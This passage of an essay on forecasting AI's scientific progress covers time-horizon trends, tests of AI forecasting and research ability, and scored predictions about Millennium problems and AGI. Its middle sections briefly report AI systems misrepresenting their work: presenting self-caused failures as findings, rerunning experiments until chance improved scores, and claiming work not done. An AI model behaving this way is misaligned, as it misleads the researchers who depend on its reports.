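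A rough correction for release delays is possible. One of the three models finished training in August or September, and Anthropic released a variant of it as Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-month delay means the best internal model can handle tasks about one and a half times as long as the best public one can. The correction grows if companies hold models back longer.

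Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's report attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but that the public cannot see most of the reasoning behind this estimate because Anthropic redacted it.

### Asking AI to forecast science

A forecaster could also ask the models themselves what is coming. In May 2026, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested how well that works. They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines and turned them into 17,429 questions, a collection they call CUSP. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain nothing. For the main comparison, Wu and colleagues scored six models on advances that came after their cutoffs. GPT-5.4,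 the best at picking the right approach, did as follows:

| Question | GPT-5.4's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four approaches will work? | 79% right | 25% by guessing |
| How could scientists solve this problem? | 5.0 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the real solution |
| Will this happen by a given date? | 49% right | 57% by always answering no |
| When will this happen? | 9.5 months too late on average | Half of its errors were above 6.5 months |

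None of the six models did better on the yes-or-no questions than always answering no. Many of these questions described an altered version of a real advance, and the models often failed to predict which version would come true. In December 2025, for example, researchers reported that certain compounds strengthen opioid pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 had rated this finding unlikely by that date and an altered version likely. When asked for a date, it answered November 2029.

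Letting the models search for information from before their cutoffs helped, but a large gap remained, so missing knowledge explains only part of the failure.

The late dates are weaker evidence than they look, because Wu and colleagues could ask only about advances that had already happened, which leaves out those taking longer than expected. Even a sensible forecaster would be late on average on such a list. Llama 3.3 had the best score for dates and the worst for choosing an approach, which suggests that it scored well on dates by habitually guessing early. The yes-or-no result doesn't have this problem and is more damaging. GPT-5.4 dates from March and newer models may do better, but someone should show that before a forecaster relies on them.

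Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, found a similar weakness with a different method. They gave models the main references of a future AI paper and asked for its title and abstract. On a scale where a perfect paraphrase scores 10, the best system scored 5.9, while a reference picked at random scored 4.3. When they had models simulate a year of AI research, the papers were less varied and less novel than those people wrote.

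For now, a forecaster can use a model to list plausible routes to a breakthrough, but should estimate its probability and date some other way.

### Choosing problems and spotting key findings

Mathematicians like Erdős had left lists of good problems, so AI didn't need to choose its own. Laboratory science has fewer such lists, so forecasters need to know whether AI can decide what to study there and recognise an important result.

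Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own work. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models got about the same background as a new employee and had one attempt at each task, without help. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements for human staff, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

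The models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so having one model review another's research may not fix these weaknesses.

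Epoch's headline result depends partly on which tasks it keeps in the test. It removed a chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If Epoch continues to remove tasks that models master, the remaining ones will always look unsolved. The best score rose 17 points in a few weeks, which is a better guide to how fast models are improving.

Other tests showed the same weakness. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* covers an experiment in which 936 agents chose their own hypotheses for 12 weeks. Reviewers who didn't know which papers came from AI rated the agents' work more rigorous, but only 20 percent of it introduced a new concept, compared with 89 percent of human papers. R&D World describes a smaller test in which two agents kept following unpromising directions and stopped with more than half of their $3,000 budgets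 unspent.

### Signs to watch in other fields

In code, AI has already found important algorithms on paper, but we don't yet know whether it can invent methods that work in practice. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a better way to train models. People had recently found a better method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains, apparently by copying older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, so a forecaster should count only results that people have checked.

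OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks are a second sign. Its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. If the odds of success keep growing at that pace, the rate will reach 70 percent around June 2027.

In laboratory science, Carnegie Mellon University tested nine AI systems on 15 open problems from specialists at US national laboratories, Inc. Russia reports. The systems wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, found breaches of scientific integrity in 114 of them, most often claims about work that the AI had not done. The ranking is doubtful because GPT-6 Astra itself came first, and human scientists agreed with it on quality only about two-thirds of the time. But a lenient grader would hardly explain so many failures. AI systems look much better on benchmarks. Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6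 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks on a computer, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

The same article describes an early sign in medicine. Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled 28 of 34 capsids, the protein shells that carry gene therapies into cells. Success in Phase II trials of drugs with AI-chosen targets would be a slower but stronger sign. If these drugs succeeded at the usual rate of 28 percent, 30 trials would produce 15 or more successes less than 1 percent of the time.

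The thresholds below are judgments rather than measurements. They are high enough that crossing one would be unlikely to result from luck or generous grading, and would justify a clearly higher probability or an earlier date.

| Field | Sign | Latest value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Share of a human-found training method's gains that AI achieves without seeing it | 15% | 50%, with an idea the AI did not copy |
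| Code | OpenAI's agents succeed on research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 35% | 70% |
| Laboratory science | AI papers on the national laboratories' problems meet all conditions | 0 of 135 | 14 of 135, with scientists as judges |
| Laboratory science | AI works out alone why an experiment failed and fixes it | Chemists did this in Molecule.one's October project | Three cases in separate laboratories, each with a result that outsiders repeat |
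| Medicine | AI helps to design gene-therapy capsids | 28 of 34 modelled accurately | An AI-designed capsid beats existing ones in animals in two outside laboratories |
| Medicine | Drugs with new, AI-chosen targets succeed in Phase II | Too few to judge | 15 of the first 30, with every failure counted |

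## Forecasts that can now be scored

A new OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, 28 years before the date AI researchers had given and earlier than most professional forecasters thought likely. OpenAI had set the model to work on all six open problems, but its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). By contrast, forecasts about jobs and medicine have more often given dates that were too early.

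### Predictions and outcomes

LEAP's report on its second survey quotes the forecasts by Demis Hassabis and the president of the Clay Institute. Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts includes those by AI researchers and by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Sam Altman's forecast comes from Mesazhi's *Më 2026 presim që AI të bëjë zbulime të vogla*. The Metaculus figures, from November 2025, appear with isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). Tim Gowers made his bet in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

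| Who | When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | December 2024 | AI solves a problem of the Millennium kind around 2054 | AI solved one in September 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2025 | DeepMind is close to solving a Millennium problem, within 12 to 18 months | OpenAI solved one after 20 months |
| President of the Clay Institute | June 2025 | AI is very far from saying anything serious about these problems | AI solved one 15 months later |
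| Eric Schmidt | July 2025 | Rapid AI progress in mathematics | Right |
| LEAP's experts (median) | August–September 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Happened in 2026, but LEAP's rules may still give a no for 2027 |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | Small discoveries in 2026, perhaps large ones in 2028 | Too slow for mathematics, about right for laboratories |
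| Metaculus | November 2025 | 38% that AI solves the next Millennium problem | It did |
| Metaculus (median) | November 2025 | Someone solves the next Millennium problem in September 2031 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
| Metaculus (median) | November 2025 | Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059 | Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026 |
| Kevin Weil | January 2026 | 2026 will do for science what 2025 did for software engineering | True of mathematics, doubtful elsewhere |
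| Tim Gowers | May 2026 | AI will soon solve many problems that are hard to explain away | Right within four months |

Hassabis came closest to predicting the event. He said that DeepMind was working with a team of mathematicians, and the press later identified their problem as Navier–Stokes. He had the right problem but the wrong company, and his date was off by about two months. His remark would be scored as wrong if it were written as "DeepMind will solve a Millennium problem by July 2026", but as right if it were written as "AI will solve one by the end of 2026".

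Schmidt's forecast was broadly right, though Todd recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy" at the time. Nobody can score it more precisely because Schmidt gave neither a probability nor a precise event.

OpenAI's Altman and Weil both made forecasts about mathematics that were too cautious. According to The Decoder, Weil said in January 2026 that he didn't think models were ready to make a groundbreaking discovery. Four months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

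Some of OpenAI's forecasts are too vague to score. The company aimed to have an "AI research intern" by September 2026, but that term doesn't specify what the system must be able to do. Its agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours that October, and judges might disagree about whether that is enough. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman wrote in June 2025 about doing a decade of research in a year or even a month, but he put it as an "if" and gave no date.

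### The researchers' median of 2054

One of the largest misses comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 replied, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought". The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, the month of the Navier–Stokes proof.

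The survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants. That could explain part of the miss, but probably not all of it, since people inside OpenAI were surprised too.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. In the same survey, the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, twelve years before the median date for solving a famous mathematical problem. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since people hadn't solved those problems either, but it is hard to see why such machines would need another twelve years. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2098.

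Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found similar effects in the 2023 data. Researchers' answers implied later dates when AI Impacts named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year. The middle half of their probabilities for full automation by 2048 ranged from 1 to 60 percent. A single median year hides nearly all of this disagreement, so Adamczewski recommends quoting at least two points, such as the years by which the probability reaches 20 and 80 percent.

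A scoring rule needs a probability for a stated date, so a median must be converted first. A rough conversion assumes the researchers saw the same chance in every year. A 50 percent chance over the 30 years to 2054 is then about 2.3 percent a year, or 4.5 percent by the end of 2026.

The survey's median date for machines that do every task better than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. When a group keeps revising its forecast in the same direction, it is sensible to forecast further in that direction than the group has.

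Metaculus did better, but some of its forecasts came from very few people. One question asks when an AI working independently will solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In August 2025 the median answer was August 2035, but only 18 people had made a forecast.

Low forecasts are often right. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The 73 forecasters settled on a 1 percent chance, and no AI system solved one by then.

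### The arguments behind LEAP's forecasts

LEAP's panel is more informative because its members had to write down their reasons. The survey covered 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The three groups largely agreed with one another, but the experts disagreed among themselves. For 2030, a quarter of them said 50 percent or more and another quarter said 10 percent or less. Across all of LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half the variation to such disagreement and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

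Panelists with high forecasts cited Hassabis, AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its progress on FrontierMath. They argued that mathematics suits AI because answers can be verified, and some singled out Navier–Stokes as a problem where numerical exploration could help.

Panelists with low forecasts replied that a gifted teenager can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Many of them thought AI would need an entirely new architecture first. One specialist wrote that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

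The first half of that sentence fairly described what happened a year later, because OpenAI's agents extended a strategy that two mathematicians had already published. The specialist wrongly assumed that known techniques couldn't take AI as far as a Millennium problem.

### How Dan Mayland reached 2, 40 and 80 percent

The superforecaster Dan Mayland explained his answers to the same question in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute. He starts by looking for wording that could decide the outcome almost by itself. "Substantially assist" is subjective, so he allowed for a generous judge. Whether a problem counted as "solved" depended on the Clay Institute, and its two-year wait brought his forecast for 2027 down to 2 percent.

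Then he looked for a base rate. One solution in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes would suggest 4 percent a year. Mayland rejected this figure because the problems are much older than the prizes, about a century on average by his estimate. He didn't turn this into a rate, but it is easy to do. Seven problems over 100 years make 700 problem-years with one solution, so the six remaining problems would yield 6/700, or about 0.9 percent a year. The chance of at least one solution in the five years to the end of 2030 is then

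1 − (1 − 0.04)⁵ ≈ 0.18 by the first method

1 − (1 − 6/700)⁵ ≈ 0.04 by the second

Both figures cover solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so most of Mayland's 40 percent for 2030 must rest on other considerations. Benchmarks contributed a little, because he thought the hardest FrontierMath questions were closer to Millennium problems than olympiad questions were. But he admitted he didn't know how much he could infer from a benchmark about problems that take years of thought. He also considered Moravec's paradox, that machines can find easy what people find hard, and the reverse, so he didn't want to rule out AI solving a problem just because it looked hopeless to him.

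The biggest factor in Mayland's forecast was Hassabis's remark. Mayland could not check whether the head of DeepMind was exaggerating, but he decided to take the remark seriously. He raised his forecast to 80 percent for 2040 because he saw a good chance of much more powerful AI by then.

His last step was a pre-mortem, in which forecasters imagine that they turned out to be wrong and ask why. Mayland's two likely reasons were that he had overestimated how hard the problems were for AI or had believed too much hype. He thought the first was more likely, and he was right.

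The median forecast for 2030 was about 20 percent among both experts and superforecasters, half of Mayland's figure. Mayland suspected that many of them hadn't seen Hassabis's remark or had given more weight to the Clay rules. The remark pointed to the wrong company, but it was still good evidence, because it showed that people working on the problem thought a solution was within reach.

### Two sets of scores

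The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Forecasts for the end of 2027 get very different scores depending on how the event is defined. The answer is yes if only the mathematics counts, but under a strict reading of LEAP's written criteria it will be no unless the Clay Institute changes its rules, because the institute's two-year wait can't end in time.

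| Forecaster | Probability for 2027 | Score on the mathematics (yes) | Score on LEAP's strict criteria (no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland | 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 |
| Todd | 7% | 0.865 | 0.005 |
| LEAP's median expert | 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| LEAP's expert at the 90th percentile | 44.5% | 0.308 | 0.198 |
| An imaginary enthusiast | 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 |

The ranking reverses between the two columns. Mayland's forecast of 2 percent scores best in the strict column and worst in the lenient one. The strict column is the fair one for him, since he was forecasting how the rules would apply. But 2 percent was very misleading for a reader who wanted to know how soon AI would be able to solve such a problem. If LEAP's judges read the rule leniently, the lenient column's scores will apply to everyone.

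Of the events forecast for 2030 and 2040, only the mathematical one has been settled. The median expert gave it 20 percent for 2030 and 60 percent for 2040, which score 0.64 and 0.16. Mayland gave it 40 and 80 percent, which score 0.36 and 0.04. On the related question of whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem, the Metaculus forecast of 38 percent scores 0.38. The ESPAI researchers' rough estimate of 4.5 percent by the end of 2026 scores 0.91.

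Scoring long-range forecasts this early favours people who give high probabilities. A question with a 2040 deadline can resolve in 2026 only if the answer is yes, so high forecasts that turn out wrong won't be scored until the deadline passes.

### What one event can show

Mayland beat the median expert on the longer dates, but one event is weak evidence that he is the better forecaster. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one in ten events given a 10 percent chance will happen, and the forecast for each of those scores 0.81. Telling bad luck from bad judgment takes more questions. If ten independent events each have a 10 percent chance, four or more will happen only about 1.3 percent of the time, so a forecaster who gave those odds and saw four happen was probably giving numbers that were too low.

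Forecasts about AI are rarely independent, though. LEAP, Metaculus and ESPAI all underestimated the same proof. An unexpectedly good year for AI models can also make forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics all too low, so ten misses may provide little more evidence than one.

A survey with several kinds of question is a better test. Epoch AI scored the forecasts that 421 people made for the AI Digest newsletter about the state of AI at the end of 2025.

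| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
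| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue and cybersecurity, while overestimating software and public concern. Those who expected such machines before 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so a person's general view of AI's future seems to be a poor guide to how accurate their one-year forecasts will be.

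### Brockman's year

Greg Brockman's one-year forecast for coding, materials science and medicine has passed its deadline. TBPN Digest summarised the forecast on October 9, 2025, so the year ended around October 9, 2026.

He was right about code, if algorithms count. Claude's attack on the signature scheme HAWK came in July. On October 5, four days before his deadline, Alman and Vassilevska Williams posted Claude's faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths, which many specialists had thought impossible. The case is weaker for everyday software, because rewriting Bun was a huge job but people already knew how to do it.

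He was wrong about materials science, where no AI result from that year stands out as these algorithms do. The best documented laboratory success, Molecule.one's project with OpenAI, was in chemistry and improved a reaction that chemists already used. In February 2026, according to R&D World, Google DeepMind was still planning an automated materials laboratory for later that year.

Whether his forecast for medicine came true depends on what "solve" means. If it means producing a proven treatment, it is fair to say he was wrong, because no new drug with an AI-chosen target had completed Phase III, and the most promising candidate, rentosertib, had only just entered it. AI may have found a molecule during the year that later turns out to cure something, but nobody can know that yet.

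Brockman's later remarks support this verdict. In November 2026, he gave medicine another 12 to 18 months. Pplware's *E se a morte passasse a ser uma escolha?* quotes him as adding, "Clearly, we need to apply it to biology and life sciences."

Brockman gave no probabilities. If he had put 70 percent on each field, and medicine counted as a no, his scores would be 0.09, 0.49 and 0.49. They average 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by putting 50 percent on each. If he meant only that a hard problem would be solved in at least one of the fields, he was right.

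### Why forecasts about mathematics were too slow

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most over those 18 months. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He also reports his own misses. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32 percent at the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 percent by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected 23 percent by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 percent a year earlier. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It passed $100 billion in July.

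One common error was to use base rates from before AI could do mathematics. Many of LEAP's low forecasters stressed that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate set by people working without AI. It was a reasonable starting point, but forecasters should have given it far less weight once models began to prove new results themselves.

Todd traces many of his errors to another assumption. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace, so he often forecast something in between. But small differences in pace compound. METR's time horizon doubled every 7 months on the older trend and every 3.6 months on the recent one. Over the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026, it would grow about 5-fold on the older trend and about 22-fold on the recent one. With a doubling time halfway between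 the two, it would grow only about 8-fold.

He also expected AI to do much better on hard exercises with known answers than on problems that need new ideas, so he gave it only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. Mathematicians made the same assumption. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (August 2025) described AI's progress on difficult problems as much faster than before. It still called the resolution of major conjectures "a distant prospect", nine months before the unit distance conjecture was resolved.

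The gap was real, but much narrower than people thought. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives figures for a separate FrontierMath collection of 49 problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI posed them. By autumn 2026, AI had solved five alone and people working with AI had solved another five. That is 20 percent, compared with 94 percent on the questions with known answers. Importance was also a poor guide to difficulty:

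| Epoch AI's rating | Solved | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

The top groups contain so few problems that one more solution would noticeably change the figures. But the figures don't support the idea that AI must finish the modest problems before it can solve an important one.

### Forecasts that came too early

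Bold AI forecasts have often been wrong. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by then.

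Todd's kinder view of company leaders is compatible with this record. The Ledger grades whether something happened by the stated date, while Todd looks at how late it was. His rule of thumb is that when a leader says six months, it has taken six to 18. Amodei's forecast roughly fits, at least inside his own company. *TIME* reported in 2026 that Claude was writing 70 to 90 percent of the code for developing new models there. The Ledger also picks the most attention-grabbing claims, which are probably less accurate than average.

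The most instructive failed forecast dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. According to the Ledger, the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes an interview in which Hinton now calls his forecast "way early" and gives two reasons. When AI makes it cheaper to read a scan, hospitals order more scans, so they still need radiologists. He also knew too little about the job, because he based his idea of it on a former student who had become a radiologist and only interpreted scans, while most radiologists do much more.

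Hinton was overconfident about a whole profession because he was thinking of one task within it. That mistake doesn't explain why other forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics, because a proof is a single task. A proof counts as soon as AI can produce it, whereas using AI in medicine may also require hospitals to reorganise.

AI can also improve faster on benchmarks than at work. Todd cites an estimate that AI has advanced 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. But Naam finds that the length of research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted.

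Mayland made a similar distinction in another LEAP forecast, about driverless taxis. He was twice as optimistic as the median expert about mathematics by 2030, but he expected driverless taxis to provide only 2.2 percent of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert said 7.3 percent. Companies have to build the cars and deal with regulators city by city, which slows the use of what AI can already do. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges.

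## Forecasts still open and what divides the forecasters

The forecasts still open differ by decades. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, said in May 2026 that AI could help people make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize within a year. The median expert on LEAP's panel doesn't expect AI to match skilled professionals at nearly all desk work until about 2050. The forecasts differ partly because people answered different questions at different times. Forecasters also disagree about whether AI's success in mathematics carries over to other fields, how much experiments slow research down, how far AI can speed up its own development, and whether it can invent new concepts.

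### The open forecasts

Dario Amodei's forecast comes from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), OpenAI's from its post *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), and Demis Hassabis's from a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Buntz (2026) reports Kevin Weil's forecast in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*. Clark spoke at Oxford University, and two Romanian-language articles cover the talk, Mediafax's *Risc existențial. Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii* and Antena 3's *Inteligența artificială se apropie de un punct SF*. The blogger Scott Alexander gives his dates in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports a poll of Anthropic's staff. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI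 researchers and executives. Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected slower progress, gave his date in the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* of Patel's podcast.

| Who | When | Forecast | Date due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years | Depends on when "powerful AI" arrives |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | AI can make more significant discoveries | 2028 and beyond |
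| Hassabis | January 2026 | 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities | End of the decade |
| Weil | February 2026 | 25 years of science in 5 | 2030 |
| LEAP's experts (median) | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI could help to make a Nobel-worthy discovery | May 2027 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI can design its own successors | End of 2028 |
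| Alexander | June 2026 | AI clever enough for 90% of knowledge jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Anthropic's staff | August 2026 | 91% of them expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery | 2030 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | 2030 |
| Erdil (median) | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Amodei's forecast has no calendar date because it counts from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defined as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, he thought something like this was a few years away. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei gave it a 90 percent chance within ten years. The compressed decades of progress he forecasts would end between 2031 and 2036 if powerful AI arrived in 2026, and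 between 2041 and 2046 if it arrived in 2036.

Weil's forecast has a date, but he introduced it with "if we can truly accelerate science". It requires science to move at an average of five times its normal pace. If science as a whole moved at its normal pace in 2026, it would have to move six times as fast over the remaining four years to deliver the other 24 years of progress. Weil's evidence in February was the small Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 had helped to solve. Buntz points out that Terence Tao called these the "lowest hanging fruit" and that the model scored 77 percent on competition mathematics but only 25 percent on open-ended research. The mathematical evidence has become far stronger since then. OpenAI's forecast of more significant discoveries from 2028 has already come true in mathematics, so it remains open only for other fields.

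Of Anthropic's staff, 91 percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but that doesn't mean they give it a 91 percent chance, since someone who thinks it 55 percent likely would also say yes. The share of US adults who expected such a discovery was 39 percent in an August survey and 44 percent in September. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #191*, 58 percent of the staff expect Claude itself to make one by 2027, and Mowshowitz thinks that share should be above 95 percent. There is also no agreed test for "Nobel-level". AlphaFold's makers received the prize four years after the program's decisive test, so a question that required an actual prize by 2030 would depend heavily on discoveries made by about now.

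TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that Anthropic's staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do now but disagree about what comes next. About a quarter of each group think current AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, even though the staff use models that nobody else can and might know something the public doesn't. Nine in ten staff expect AI to carry out research on its own by 2027, compared with only 38 percent of the public. The staff may have a better view of the trend, but they also work for a company whose value depends on it.

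LEAP's panel used a stricter definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50 percent around 2057. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047 under the same condition.

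This survey closed on May 11, nine days before OpenAI announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, so the panel had seen none of the year's major results. Another of its forecasts already looks too slow. The median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time in 2030. In May, the record at that success rate was 3.1 hours. Even if the record doubled only every seven months, it would pass eight hours around the end of February 2027.

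Patel shortened his forecast, and a major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. On the Limitless Podcast, he had put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60 percent, and earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* that on November 13 Patel said AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away", and possibly only months.

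Erdil's forecasts have also moved earlier. In April 2025, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), his dates were 2045 or later, and he thought it implausible that AI would improve itself ever faster in an intelligence explosion. By November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

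Better definitions would only partly narrow the gap between these dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### Whether success carries over from fields with cheap checking

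AI has done best where a computer can easily check answers. Optimists argue that training on such problems also teaches models skills that work elsewhere. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei says models already generalise well beyond the tasks they trained on. For example, a company can automate a software engineer's work, although no test can verify the whole company. Mowshowitz adds that people can often check many parts of a piece of work that nobody can check as a whole. In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said in April that a physicist gave OpenAI's model a problem he had been stuck on for some time and had a solution twelve hours later. This is one anecdote from the company that sells the model, and a calculation in physics is much closer to mathematics than an experiment is.

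The sceptics have an example from astronomy. In his interview *Terence Tao*, Patel points out that Copernicus's model, with circular orbits around the sun, predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older model with the Earth at the centre. An automatic evaluator that scored theories on accuracy would have rejected the better one. People kept working on Copernicus's model for reasons they still can't state precisely enough to turn into a training score. *Grant Sanderson*, Patel's interview with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, puts the time needed to judge a conceptual breakthrough at up to a century.

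Sanderson has also been right on this question before. Three years earlier, Patel had asked him whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can, and he replied that it would be one more benchmark. Amodei himself cites hard-to-verify tasks as one of his main reasons for doubt, though he thinks AI would still master everything verifiable.

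So far, skills have carried over only partly. Models that prove famous theorems can also read raw DNA and plan chemical reactions, which you wouldn't expect from the sceptics' argument alone. But they have done poorly at choosing experiments and interpreting the results, as in Epoch AI's tests.

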